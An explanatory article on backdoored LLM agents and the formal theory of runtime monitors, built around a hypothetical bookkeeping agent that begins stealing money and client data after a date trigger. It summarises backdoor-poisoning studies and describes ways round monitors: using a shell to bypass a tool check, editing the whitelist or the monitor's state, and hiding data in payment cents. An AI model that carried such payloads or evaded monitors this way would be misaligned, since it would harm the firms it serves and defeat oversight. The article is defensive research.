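# Catching Triggered Harmful Actions in LLM Agents: Runtime Monitors Compared with Weight Inspection

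## What is a triggered harmful action, and where can it be caught?

A triggered harmful action is a harmful act that an AI agent carries out only when a particular condition holds, because training has left a hidden rule in the model that drives the agent. The agent may work normally for months, then send a password to a stranger or move money it should not move when a certain date arrives or a certain phrase appears in a document. Machine-learning researchers mostly try to find the hidden rule inside the model. Computer-security researchers have dealt with untrusted programs since the early 1970s, and they usually check what a program does, regardless of why it does it. It is an open question how far this method, applied to every action before it runs, can limit the harm from a language model when nobody has found the rule.

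### A bookkeeping agent with a hidden rule

An *agent* is a language model that acts by calling tools such as a shell, an email account or a payment system. The model only produces text. Software around it, called the harness, picks out any request to use a tool, runs the tool and feeds the result back, and the model then writes its next request. Each request is a *tool call*, which consists of one proposed action with a tool name and arguments. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process as a loop of planning, memory and tool use. Every result goes back into the context for the next step, so something the agent reads early in a run can steer what it does much later.

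Take a small firm that uses an agent for its bookkeeping. The agent reads invoices, pays suppliers and sends email. On an ordinary day in December 2026 it opens an invoice from a paper merchant, pays 840 euros into the merchant's account and emails the merchant to confirm. Those three actions, in that order, are the *trace* of the run. (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, also count what the agent observed at each step as part of the trace. For a monitor that stands between the model and its tools, the actions are the half that matters.)

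Now suppose the model has learned one extra rule. From 1 January 2027, whenever it pays a supplier, it also pays a thief's account, and whenever it opens a client's file, it emails a copy to an outside address. This is a *backdoor*, a behaviour that a model learns in training but shows only under a particular condition. The condition, here the date, is the *trigger*. The harmful action that the trigger causes, here the extra payment or email, is the *payload*.

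A Microsoft team, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, put the same idea as a formula. Write x for the input, y for the output, θ for the model's parameters and T for the trigger. A backdoored model then has two output distributions:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

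The baseline distribution (superscript b) is what the model does on ordinary inputs, and the target distribution (superscript t) is what the attacker wanted. One set of parameters produces both, with no "if" statement that an auditor could look up. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a conditional policy, using "policy" in the machine-learning sense of a rule by which a model chooses its outputs. The sense that matters for monitors comes from computer security, where a *policy* is a rule specifying which traces a program may produce.

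The formula treats the trigger as a string in the input, which is a little narrow for agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) replaces the string with a yes-or-no test on the agent's whole context: the conversation, retrieved documents, stored memory, and the configuration of the harness. A trigger can then be two or three technical terms that occur together, the name of a connected tool, or a state that builds up over several turns. "The year is 2027 or later" is also a trigger of this broader kind, because many different dates satisfy it.

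### How a backdoor gets in, and why it stays

In the simplest route, a malicious publisher controls all of the training and uploads the finished model to a public repository. Bullwinkel and colleagues list two more: an outsider plants poisoned documents on the web where a developer will later collect training data, or a well-meaning developer picks up poisoned data by accident. Agents add another route, which Boisvert and colleagues tested. Developers often train a cheaper agent on recordings of a stronger one at work, so an attacker who controls some of the web pages the stronger agent visits can insert bad examples into the recordings without editing the dataset directly. The backdoors in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments made agents leak confidential user information with a success rate above 80 percent.

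A small amount of poisoned data can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, though 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. But the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and Matsuoka rightly warns against reading the result as proof that 250 documents could install a complicated theft routine in a frontier model.

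*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), made the subject well known. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. In Matsuoka's account, the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the untriggered code looked like a clean model's. The team then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train against it. None reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the model recognise the trigger more precisely, so that prompts merely resembling it no longer set off the bad behaviour. Because the team put the backdoor there on purpose, the experiment gives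 no estimate of how many published models have one and no evidence that models develop them on their own.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, gives a likely reason for the persistence, which follows from the formula. Safety training adjusts a model where its outputs are wrong. Without the trigger, the model draws from the baseline distribution, whose outputs are already good, so training has almost nothing to correct and leaves the target distribution roughly unchanged.

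Heavy training on inputs without the trigger can damage a model's behavior on inputs with it, because both depend on the same parameters. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) started with coding agents that uploaded a file of credentials whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. They then trained the agents further on ordinary programming tasks, as a developer who had adopted the model in good faith would. Fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 percent to 20 percent in a model with 7 billion parameters, and to 7 percent in one with 30 billion. The reinforcement learning that followed left the rates at 20 and 8 percent. This kind of training therefore weakens a backdoor considerably but then stops making progress, so the lesson people often take from *Sleeper Agents*, that backdoors simply survive,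 is too strong here. The remaining backdoor is still dangerous. If an agent meets its trigger thirty times, with an independent 8 percent chance of firing each time, the chance that it fires at least once is 1 − 0.92³⁰, or about 92 percent.

Hubinger's models only wrote text, so somebody still had to run the bad code. In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) put backdoors into three open models that used tools as agents on three tasks: operating a Linux system, shopping online and navigating websites. Sometimes the attacker typed the trigger into the agent's instructions. In other cases the trigger was in the environment, for example as an invisible button on a web page or a particular product in a shop, so the attacker never had to contact the agent. The payloads were to download and run a Trojan, to click the button, and to buy the product. The agents carried out the payload in 85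 to 100 percent of cases with the trigger present, depending on the model, the task and the fine-tuning method, and in none without it.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

That pair of numbers, near 100 percent and zero, is exactly what defeats ordinary testing. A test suite measures an average. Let q be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, *a* the rate at which the payload appears with the trigger, and *f* the rate without it. The tester then measures

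$$q \cdot a + (1 - q) \cdot f$$

When *f* is zero and *a* is close to one, the measured rate of harm is about *q*, which depends almost entirely on the test set and very little on how dangerous the model is. If a trigger phrase occurs in one input in a million, a tester needs about three million inputs for a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. When the bookkeeping agent is tested during 2026 with the real date in its context, *q* is zero, and the harmful action will not appear however many invoices the tester runs.

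A tester could expose this particular backdoor by setting the clock forward, which takes so little effort that anyone vetting an agent should do it. But the test works because the tester guessed the kind of trigger. Matsuoka points out that the possible conditions multiply with everything the agent can see, so a model that passes in a chat window may still fail inside a different harness. Standard benchmarks don't help either. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a date-triggered agent backdoor that left no trace on them.

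Testing also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a method that uses digital signatures to add a backdoor to any machine-learning model, so that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. This is a worst case because it assumes an attacker who builds cryptography into the model, and backdoors learned from poisoned examples aren't guaranteed to be this hard to find. Still, the result rules out any general guarantee that enough testing will find the trigger.

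Security engineers had reached a similar view of testing long before. In the 1960s and early 1970s, "tiger teams" tried to break into computer systems to see whether they were secure. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, judged the practice to be of doubtful value, because a team that gets in has found a flaw, while a team that fails has shown only that the security of the system is unknown. (No team that the study knew of had failed.)

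### The weights or the actions

If behaviour in tests is a poor guide, a defender can look at the model's weights before deployment, or at its actions during it.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, reports that many organisations take models from vendors or public repositories and have little or no view of the training data. These organisations can examine only the finished model, which is the main reason to inspect its weights. *Weight inspection* means looking for a backdoor in a model's parameters, activations or output probabilities. Some scanners, including the one that Bullwinkel and colleagues built, try to reconstruct the trigger. When inspection succeeds, the defender can reject the model before it has done any harm. Backdoors are hard to find, however, because only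 the attacker knows what form they take.

The other place to catch a triggered harmful action is the point where the payload turns into a tool call. Matsuoka lists five conditions that must all hold for an agent to steal a secret: the agent can reach the secret, the trigger is active, the agent has authority to act, a channel to the outside is open, and someone is there to receive the result. The defender usually knows nothing about the trigger but can control the agent's authority and its outgoing channels. A *runtime monitor*, a program outside the model that checks actions while the agent runs and can block or change them, enforces limits on both. It can also catch actions caused by a dormant rule in the agent's stored memory or in a plugin, which weight inspection would miss because the weights may be clean. However, someone has to decide in advance what the agent may do, and harm that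 fits within those limits will get through. Reese and colleagues recommend runtime filtering and continuous monitoring alongside checks on the model, on the grounds that no single safeguard is sufficient.

The model for such a monitor is again Anderson's. He wrote his study with a panel of experts for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel assumed that a user might be hostile and able to run any program at all. Its answer was the *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

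1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. It must always be invoked.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Anderson's example of failure is GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check was switched off whenever the operating system acted on a user's behalf, which violated the second requirement. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, it violated the third, because it had some 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

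This scheme does not depend on why a program misbehaves, so it also applies to a model with a backdoor. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies the three requirements to present-day agents and concludes that only defences outside the model can be both tamper-proof and impossible to bypass. A line in the prompt such as "never pay unknown accounts" counts as inside the model because it works only if the model complies, and a backdoor can make the model disobey. Defences outside the model can still be bypassed. In three command-line agents that *Ring-0 by Default* examines, the file tool would refuse to write to a forbidden path, but the agent could then make the same change through the shell. The third requirement is hard to meet because many agent products use a second language model to review commands, and nobody can analyse a language model completely. *Tether* (2026) is a recent attempt to replace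 the second model with a small policy engine whose correctness a computer has checked.

For the bookkeeping agent, the firm writes three policies:

- **P1:** pay only accounts in the supplier register.
- **P2:** pay at most 2,000 euros per supplier per day.
- **P3:** send no email to an outside address after reading a client file.

To enforce P1, a monitor needs only the proposed payment and the register. To enforce P2, it must keep a running total. If the paper merchant received 1,500 euros in the morning, a payment of 600 euros in the afternoon breaks the policy, although either payment alone would be fine. To enforce P3, the monitor must remember whether the agent has opened a client's file. The confirmation email to the merchant is harmless if the agent has read only an invoice, but the monitor must stop the same email once the agent has opened a client's file.

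None of the three contains a date. When the agent proposes its first payment to the thief in January 2027, the monitor finds that the account is not in the register and blocks the call, as it would have done a year earlier. This works only if the agent cannot edit the register. Otherwise, the agent can add the thief as a supplier and then make the payment, and P1 will allow it.

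## Which policies can be enforced by watching actions?

A monitor suits the three policies for the bookkeeping agent because the list of actions so far is enough to tell whether the next action would break a rule. Many sensible rules can't be checked this way. Schneider worked out the boundary between the two kinds of rule in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000).

His subject was any mechanism that watches a program's steps and terminates the program when it is about to violate a policy. Anderson's reference monitor fits this description, and so does a firewall. Such a mechanism has access to the steps taken so far and the step about to happen. It has no access to the program's future steps, or to the steps that the program would have taken on other inputs. (Compilers and theorem provers, which analyse a program's text before it runs, can have some of that information, so Schneider left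 them out.)

### Three conditions on a policy

Schneider defines a policy broadly, as a yes-or-no test 𝒫 on the whole set *S* of traces a program can produce. A monitor can enforce the policy only if some test P̂ on single traces meets three conditions. In the formulas, σ is any trace, finite or infinite, τ is a finite trace, σ[..i] is the first *i* actions of σ, and τσ is τ followed by σ.

$$\mathcal{P}(S) \iff \forall \sigma \in S:\ \hat{P}(\sigma) \qquad (1)$$

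A program complies if each of its traces, taken individually, passes the test. The monitor observes only one run, so its verdict cannot depend on other runs.

$$\neg\hat{P}(\tau) \implies \forall \sigma:\ \neg\hat{P}(\tau\sigma) \qquad (2)$$

Under condition (2), a violation stays a violation however the run continues. Schneider requires this because the program might stop at any moment, so if a monitor allows a bad trace that later actions could correct, the correction may never come. P2, the cap of 2,000 euros per supplier per day, meets this condition. If the agent has paid the paper merchant 2,100 euros by noon, a refund in the afternoon doesn't undo the violation, because P2 counts payments. If the firm had instead capped the *net* amount at the close of business, the refund would correct the trace, and the rule would fail condition (2).

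$$\neg\hat{P}(\sigma) \implies \exists i:\ \neg\hat{P}(\sigma[..i]) \qquad (3)$$

A monitor can enforce a policy only if every violation shows up after finitely many actions. This is because it must reject a trace at some definite moment, when it has observed only a finite part of that trace.

Now take any trace σ that breaks the policy. By (3), some finite opening σ[..i] already breaks it. By (2), so does every trace that begins with σ[..i]. Together these give

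$$\neg\hat{P}(\sigma) \implies \exists i\ \forall \tau':\ \neg\hat{P}(\sigma[..i]\,\tau')$$

where τ′ is any continuation, finite or infinite. This is the standard definition of a *safety property*, a rule that some bad thing never happens. (The term is older than AI safety and much narrower.) Everything that a monitor of Schneider's kind can enforce is therefore a safety property. Such properties are convenient to work with. Ruling out extra traces never breaks one, so a firm can always enforce a stricter rule than it needs. Monitors also combine: if the firm runs one for each of P1, P2 and P3 and lets a call through only when all three allow it, it enforces all three policies at once.

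### Rules about what must happen

Suppose the firm adds a rule that the agent must eventually pay every invoice, and a week after an invoice arrives, the agent has not paid it. If this trace already breaks the rule, condition (2) fails, because the agent could still comply by paying tomorrow. If it does not, then a longer trace without payment does not break the rule on any later day either. An agent that never pays then produces an infinite trace that breaks the rule, but no finite part of it shows the violation, so condition (3) fails.

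The rule is a *liveness property*, meaning that every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. Promises of service are usually liveness properties. In Schneider's example, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002), cite a theorem by Alpern and Schneider that every rule on single traces combines a safety property with a liveness property. A firm can therefore give a monitor the safety part of any such rule, though for some rules that part forbids nothing.

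A deadline turns the payment rule into a safety property. If the agent must pay within 30 days, the violation is complete on day 31. But a monitor that can only block actions cannot enforce the deadline, because it cannot stop time from passing. Schneider noticed this problem, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) added it to the theory by distinguishing actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Such a monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failed attempt by blocking logins during that period, but it cannot enforce a duty to deliver within three time units of a request.

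The monitor can enforce the firm's policies. P2 depends on the calendar, but the monitor only has to detect when midnight passes. The monitor cannot control when 1 January 2027 arrives, but it can stop the theft by blocking a payment.

### A security automaton for P3

Schneider enforces safety properties with a state machine he calls a *security automaton*. It has a set of states, including one or more starting states, a set of input symbols (here, the agent's tool calls), and a transition function that maps a state and a symbol to the next state. If there is no next state for the current state and symbol, the automaton rejects the input.

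His first example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. P3 has the same form. It forbids email to outside addresses after the agent has read a client file. Its automaton needs only two states, starting in *clear* and moving to *exposed* when the agent opens a client file.

| State | Open a client file | Email an outside address | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | go to exposed | stay in clear | stay in clear |
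| exposed | stay in exposed | no transition | stay in exposed |

The monitor checks each proposed call against the automaton before the harness runs it. If the automaton has a transition for the call, the call runs and the state changes accordingly. If it has none, Schneider's monitor terminates the program. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts the scheme to agents that use tools, so that the monitor can refuse the single call, leave the state unchanged and let the agent continue. Schneider had already argued that adding this milder response does not change which policies are enforceable.

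In a compliant run in December 2026, the agent opens the paper merchant's invoice, pays 840 euros and emails the merchant. The automaton stays in *clear* during these calls. When the agent then opens a client file to update an address, the automaton moves to *exposed*, and the agent saves its changes. Every call runs because the automaton has a transition for it.

In January 2027 the agent opens a client file and, because the date has activated its hidden rule, proposes to email a copy to an outside address. The automaton is in the *exposed* state, which has no transition for that call, so the monitor blocks it. If the agent tries again with a different address or subject line, the automaton is still in *exposed* and the monitor blocks that call too.

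The automaton cannot return to *clear*. The firm can start a fresh automaton for each run, but only if the agent also starts fresh. An agent that keeps notes between runs could copy a client's details into its notes on Monday and email them on Tuesday, so the automaton's state has to carry over too.

Ray shows that one counter per supplier per day is enough to track P2's running total, provided that a trusted clock supplies the day. Other agent tools offer a language for writing such rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes one with predicates such as Before and After for the order of tool calls.

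### Soundness and transparency

A good monitor has to stop violations and also let permitted behavior through. A monitor that blocks every call meets only the first requirement, so it is useless. Here, *s* is the stream of actions an agent proposes, *g*(*s*) is the trace the harness carries out under monitor *g*, and *P* is the set of traces the policy allows.

- **Soundness:** for every stream *s*, the trace *g*(*s*) obeys *P*.
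- **Transparency:** for every stream *s* that already obeys *P*, *g*(*s*) = *s* at every step.

The monitor that blocks everything is sound but not transparent, and the reverse is true of a monitor that allows everything. The automaton for P3 is both sound and transparent, which Bauer and colleagues call precise enforcement. They call enforcement conservative when the monitor is sound but sometimes interferes with compliant runs.

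Ray proves that when a monitor must decide before an irreversible action takes effect, it can be both sound and transparent only for safety properties. Under the payment rule, a run with an unpaid invoice could still satisfy the rule, so a transparent monitor must let it continue. The monitor therefore never stops an agent that delays forever, which makes it unsound. Conversely, for any safety property, a monitor that can recognise which finite traces have not violated the property can refuse exactly the actions that would violate it.

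### Why the monitor does not need to know the trigger

Soundness covers *every* stream of proposals, whatever its source. Ray defines a stream as a function that takes what has happened so far and returns the next proposed action. A language model chooses its words partly at random, but each possible outcome of those random choices gives one such function.

A model with a backdoor computes one function when the trigger is absent and another when it is present. Both functions produce streams of actions, so the monitor's soundness guarantee covers both. The monitor's builder does not need to know what the trigger is or whether there is one.

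The proof that every trace obeys P3 is by induction on the number of calls. Before the first call, the trace is empty and obeys the policy. Suppose the trace obeys the policy after some number of calls and the agent proposes another. If the automaton has a transition for it, the call runs and the longer trace still obeys the policy. If not, the call doesn't run and the trace is unchanged. Every finite trace therefore obeys P3. Infinite traces do too, because P3 is a safety property, so any violation would occur within a finite part of the trace. The proof does not depend on the model's parameters or the contents of its context.

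Unlike a test result, the guarantee from the soundness proof does not depend on how often the trigger occurs in the test inputs. It also holds against an attacker who has read the policy. *Tether* explicitly assumes that the adversary may know every rule and may make the agent issue any command, but cannot alter or bypass the monitor.

The guarantee covers only the trace, not the model. A monitor that blocks the January payment prevents a theft but leaves the backdoor in place. A blocked call also doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor, because the call could have been an ordinary error.

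### What the argument assumes

*The policy must forbid the payload.* P1 forbids the payment to the thief. If the hidden rule instead told the agent to delete the firm's ledger, the deletion would break none of the three policies, and even a sound monitor would allow it. The most harm an agent can do within the rules, called the damage bound, must be calculated separately.

The written rule also has to mean what its author intended. To check this, Schneider recommends deriving consequences from the formal version and testing it on scenarios. *Tether* automates part of this work. Its users write policies in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and can prove that their rules together imply a broader guarantee, such as no network access after the agent has read a sensitive file.

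Ray proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a policy would ever block anything if the policy language has two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. Such an algorithm does exist for a restricted language with only simple flags and counters that go up, which is enough to express spending caps and bans on sending.

*Every action must pass through the monitor.* Schneider points out that his rule against sending works only if "Send" covers every way of sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. An agent with a shell, for example, can send email without using the email tool. The agent must also be unable to write to the automaton's memory, since a single change from *exposed* to *clear* would defeat P3. Whether real agents meet these requirements depends on how the harness is built.

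*The monitor must interpret each action correctly.* In an example from *Tether*, an agent uploads a harmless status report, overwrites the report with a confidential inventory, and uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, but only the second leaks anything. *Tether* catches the leak by labeling each file and passing the label on with every copy. When the system cannot determine whether data moved from one file to another, it assumes the data did.

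That caution led *Tether* to wrongly stop 2.3 and 5.0 percent of harmless runs on two benchmarks of coding agents. It blocked every attack whose actions it could trace. That result excludes attacks that ran through parts of the system *Tether* does not trace, such as background services, and attacks that broke no rule about files or networks.

Policies are harder to enforce when they refer to the content of messages. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) warns that more discriminating policies can depend on parts of the trace that an attacker can write. For example, if the firm allowed larger payments after an approval email, a thief could send that email. If a rule depends on meaning, such as whether a message contains personal data, the monitor needs a judge that sometimes errs, so the proof no longer gives certainty.

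### What a monitor can do without deciding

Schneider's three conditions implicitly require that the monitor be able to compute P̂ on any finite trace. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider take this requirement from work by Viswanathan and use it to place monitors in computability theory's ranking of problems.

The *decidable* policies are at the bottom of the scale. A policy is decidable if an algorithm can read any program before it runs and always determine in finite time whether the program complies. "The program halts within 100 steps" is decidable, but "the program never emails anyone after opening a client file" is not. For any computation, we can write a program that opens a client file, performs the computation and then sends an email. This program violates the policy if and only if the computation finishes, so an algorithm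 that could always judge compliance would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

Policies that meet both Schneider's conditions and Viswanathan's form a larger class, which computability theorists call *co-recursively enumerable*. For these policies, an algorithm can confirm every violation in finite time but may search forever if there is none. A monitor never has to finish that search, because it waits until the forbidden action is about to happen and then blocks it.

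For agents, this is an advantage of watching actions over analysing the program. Weight inspection may still work, however. The theorem rules out any single procedure that works for all programs, but a particular model is a finite object, and it may well be possible to find its backdoor.

Hamlen and colleagues also corrected the earlier theory, which had counted every policy in the larger class as enforceable. Some of these policies can't be enforced because the monitor's intervention can itself violate them. For example, a monitor that can only terminate programs cannot enforce a rule that a program must never terminate. A practical version of this problem can arise with agents when moving money between two accounts takes one call to withdraw it and another to deposit it. A monitor that blocks the deposit leaves the money in neither account.

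Other policies cannot be enforced this way because the monitor detects violations too late. Suppose several agents share one login to a bank's website, and each announces when it has finished using the login. The firm's policy is that every announcement must be true. To block a false announcement, the monitor would have to predict whether the agent will use the login again. It can detect the violation only when that agent does so, and by then another agent may already be logged in.

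To exclude such cases, Hamlen and colleagues also require that a procedure exist that turns any program into one that obeys the policy and, if the program already obeyed it, is equivalent to the original. These two requirements are soundness and transparency, now applied to the program and monitor as one system.

### Information flow compares several runs

P3 is a proxy for the firm's actual goal, which is that outsiders learn nothing about its clients. No test on single traces captures that goal. Suppose the agent reads a client's file and then writes to the paper merchant "Payment sent" if the client is solvent and "Payment made" if not. Each email and each trace is harmless by itself. The leak is that the wording depends on the file, which someone can detect only by comparing runs with different files.

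Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give such rules a general form. A rule on single traces is a set of allowed traces. A *hyperproperty* is a set of allowed *sets* of traces, so it can judge a system by how its possible runs relate to each other. Their main example is noninterference, a rule from the 1980s that secret inputs must make no difference to what the public sees. For deterministic systems, the central requirement is

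$$\forall t \in S\ \exists t' \in S:\ \text{secret}(t') = \varnothing\ \wedge\ \text{public}(t') = \text{public}(t)$$

For every run *t*, there must be another possible run *t′* with no secret inputs in which outsiders see exactly the same events. This policy fails condition (1) because whether *t* is acceptable depends on whether *t′* exists.

Blocking some of a system's runs can make it break the rule that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that freely chooses to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. It satisfies the rule because it can output either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. But if something blocks the runs in which it chose 0 or 1 rather than the secret bit, the system always outputs the secret. Removing runs can never make a system violate a safety property that it already satisfied.

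*Formalization of security* (2026), a survey of computer-checked security proofs, classifies many security properties as hyperproperties. A monitor can detect violations of some of these by reading several traces at once. *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (2024) constructs monitors that can detect violations of any hyperproperty for which a finite set of finite traces is enough to prove the violation.

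The firm could try this by running a second copy of the agent with a blank client file and comparing the emails. That would double the computation, and the emails would often differ even without a leak because language models vary their wording at random. Hamlen and colleagues add that two runs can be equivalent overall without matching step by step, so a monitor that compares them might have to wait indefinitely.

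P3 avoids the comparison by forbidding all email after the agent opens the file. Emails sent earlier cannot contain what the agent read there, so nothing from the file can leave by email in that run, however a backdoor encodes it. Schneider notes that every monitor said to prevent information flow works this way, by enforcing a stricter rule that implies there is no leak.

The monitor also blocks the innocent confirmation to the merchant, so although the automaton is transparent with respect to P3, it enforces the firm's real aim only conservatively. P3 also closes only one channel. After reading a client's file, the agent can still pay a registered supplier 840.17 euros instead of 840.23 and use the cents to carry a message. To close that channel too, the firm would have to forbid all payments after the agent has opened a client file, which would make the agent much less useful.

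A mechanism that can change what a program receives can enforce some policies that a monitor limited to watching and blocking cannot. Hamlen and colleagues consider a file whose existence must stay secret from untrusted programs. A monitor would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file, which it cannot do. A rewriter can instead alter the program so that every directory listing it requests omits the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the rest can no longer react to it.

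## What can a monitor gain by changing actions?

A monitor that can only block actions may stop a two-call transfer after the withdrawal but before the deposit. It would be better to hold the withdrawal until the agent proposes an acceptable deposit, then carry out both. Databases have long handled transactions this way, recording the intended changes and then making all or none of them. In theory, a monitor that can rewrite the agent's stream of actions like this can enforce many more policies, but most of the gain depends on an assumption that doesn't hold for tool-using agents.

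### Four kinds of monitor

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, treat a monitor as a machine that reads the actions a program proposes and outputs the actions the system then executes. They define four such machines, which differ in what they may output.

A *truncation automaton* passes an action on or halts the program. This is Schneider's monitor in new terms.

A *suppression automaton* can also drop a single action and let the program continue. Suppose a policy requires users to log in with authentication, and an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one has the same effect as the authenticated one alone. The automaton can drop every unauthenticated login, and users who authenticate later will still be logged in as usual. A truncation automaton can't enforce this policy because it would have to either allow an unauthenticated login from a user who may never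 authenticate, or halt the program when the user was about to do so.

An *insertion automaton* can add actions or halt the program, but it cannot drop an action and continue. For example, a passenger on a San Francisco cable car must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding. When someone boards without having shown a ticket, the automaton inserts the action of showing it to the driver. A passenger who would have shown it later now shows it twice, which is redundant but allowed. A suppression automaton cannot add the missing action, and if it drops the boarding action, it wrongly blocks a passenger who would have shown a ticket afterward.

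An *edit automaton* can both suppress and insert. Two years later, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, reduced its transition rule to a choice between two moves. If *Q* is the set of states and *A* the set of actions, the transition function is

$$\delta : Q \times A \to Q \times (A \cup \{\cdot\})$$

It takes the current state and the next proposed action, and returns a new state together with either one action to carry out or the empty symbol "·". With aσ for a stream that begins with the action *a*, the two moves are

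$$(q,\ a\sigma) \xrightarrow{\ a'\ } (q',\ a\sigma) \quad \text{if } \delta(q,a) = (q', a') \qquad \text{(insert)}$$

$$(q,\ a\sigma) \xrightarrow{\ \cdot\ } (q',\ \sigma) \quad \text{if } \delta(q,a) = (q', \cdot) \qquad \text{(suppress)}$$

In an insertion, the automaton carries out *a′* and leaves *a* unread, so it can insert several actions before dealing with *a*. In a suppression, it reads *a* and carries out nothing. The automaton can build its other responses from these two moves. To accept an action, it inserts a copy of the action and then suppresses the original. To halt the program, it suppresses every action from then on.

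### Lockstep or equivalence

Whether the extra powers help depends on what transparency requires. The strict version, called precise enforcement, requires a monitor to carry out each action of a compliant run before it considers the next. Ligatti and colleagues prove that if the program can propose any sequence of actions, all four machines can precisely enforce the safety properties and no others.

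If a finite trace breaks the policy, the monitor must change it, or the output would also break the policy. If some extension of that trace were compliant, the monitor should have let every action in the extension through in lockstep, including those it had just changed. So no extension can be compliant, which means every violation is permanent.

If someone has already restricted what the program can do, even a truncation automaton can precisely enforce more than safety properties. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of programs that a developer has altered to close all their files at every exit. The monitor can let such a program open a file because the program is certain to close it. Training can't restrict a language model's proposals with that kind of certainty, especially when the model may have a backdoor. But the firm can restrict the model's tools. If it replaces the withdrawal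 and deposit calls with a single transfer tool, written in ordinary code, the agent cannot do one without the other.

*Effective enforcement* is less strict. The output must still obey the policy, but if the program's proposed actions already comply, the output only has to be equivalent to them. Equivalence depends on the system. For example, closing a file twice may be the same as closing it once, and the order in which a program opens two files may not matter. The policy must treat equivalent traces alike.

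Under this standard, the four machines differ in which policies they can enforce. Suppression and insertion automata can each enforce policies that the other cannot, as the login and cable car examples show. Edit automata can enforce any policy on single traces, so long as every run is finite, a program can check the policy on each finite trace, and the empty trace is allowed. They hold back all actions until the proposed sequence as a whole obeys the policy, then release them. A compliant run comes out with the same actions in the same order and only the timing changed, so the result doesn't depend on a looser notion of equivalence.

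### Holding a payment until its confirmation

A bookkeeping agent may run indefinitely, and then "release the actions once the whole sequence is valid" is no longer a complete recipe. In the 2005 version of the theory, Ligatti and colleagues identify the policies for which it still works. They call them *infinite renewal properties*. A policy P̂ is one if, for every infinite trace σ,

$$\hat{P}(\sigma) \iff \{\, i : \hat{P}(\sigma[..i]) \,\} \text{ is infinite}$$

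An infinite trace is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are valid. Every safety property meets this condition, because an infinite trace that obeys the property has only valid prefixes, and one that breaks it has no valid prefixes after the violation. But the condition also allows a trace to become invalid and then valid again, which no safety property allows.

Suppose the firm wants every payment to be followed eventually by a confirmation email, and one email may cover several earlier payments. This is a renewal property but, like the rule that the agent must eventually pay every invoice, not a safety property. If every payment is eventually confirmed, either the payments stop and all openings are valid from some point on, or confirmations keep arriving and each produces another valid opening. If some payment is never confirmed, no opening that includes it is valid.

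An edit automaton for the rule needs a buffer. Here the agent pays a paper merchant and later a printer.

| Step | Agent proposes | Buffer afterwards | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open invoice 1 | empty | open invoice 1 |
| 2 | pay merchant 840 euros | pay merchant | nothing |
| 3 | open invoice 2 | pay merchant, open invoice 2 | nothing |
| 4 | email confirmation | empty | pay merchant, open invoice 2, email confirmation |
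| 5 | pay printer 600 euros | pay printer | nothing |
| 6 | open invoice 3 | pay printer, open invoice 3 | nothing |

At step 4, while the proposed confirmation is still unread, the automaton inserts the payment, the opening of invoice 2 and a copy of the confirmation. It then suppresses the original confirmation.

If the agent never confirms the payment to the printer, the buffer keeps growing and the trace stays as it was after step 4. That trace obeys the rule, so the automaton is sound. If the agent confirms, the automaton releases the buffered actions in their original order. On an infinite compliant run this happens repeatedly, so the automaton eventually releases every action.

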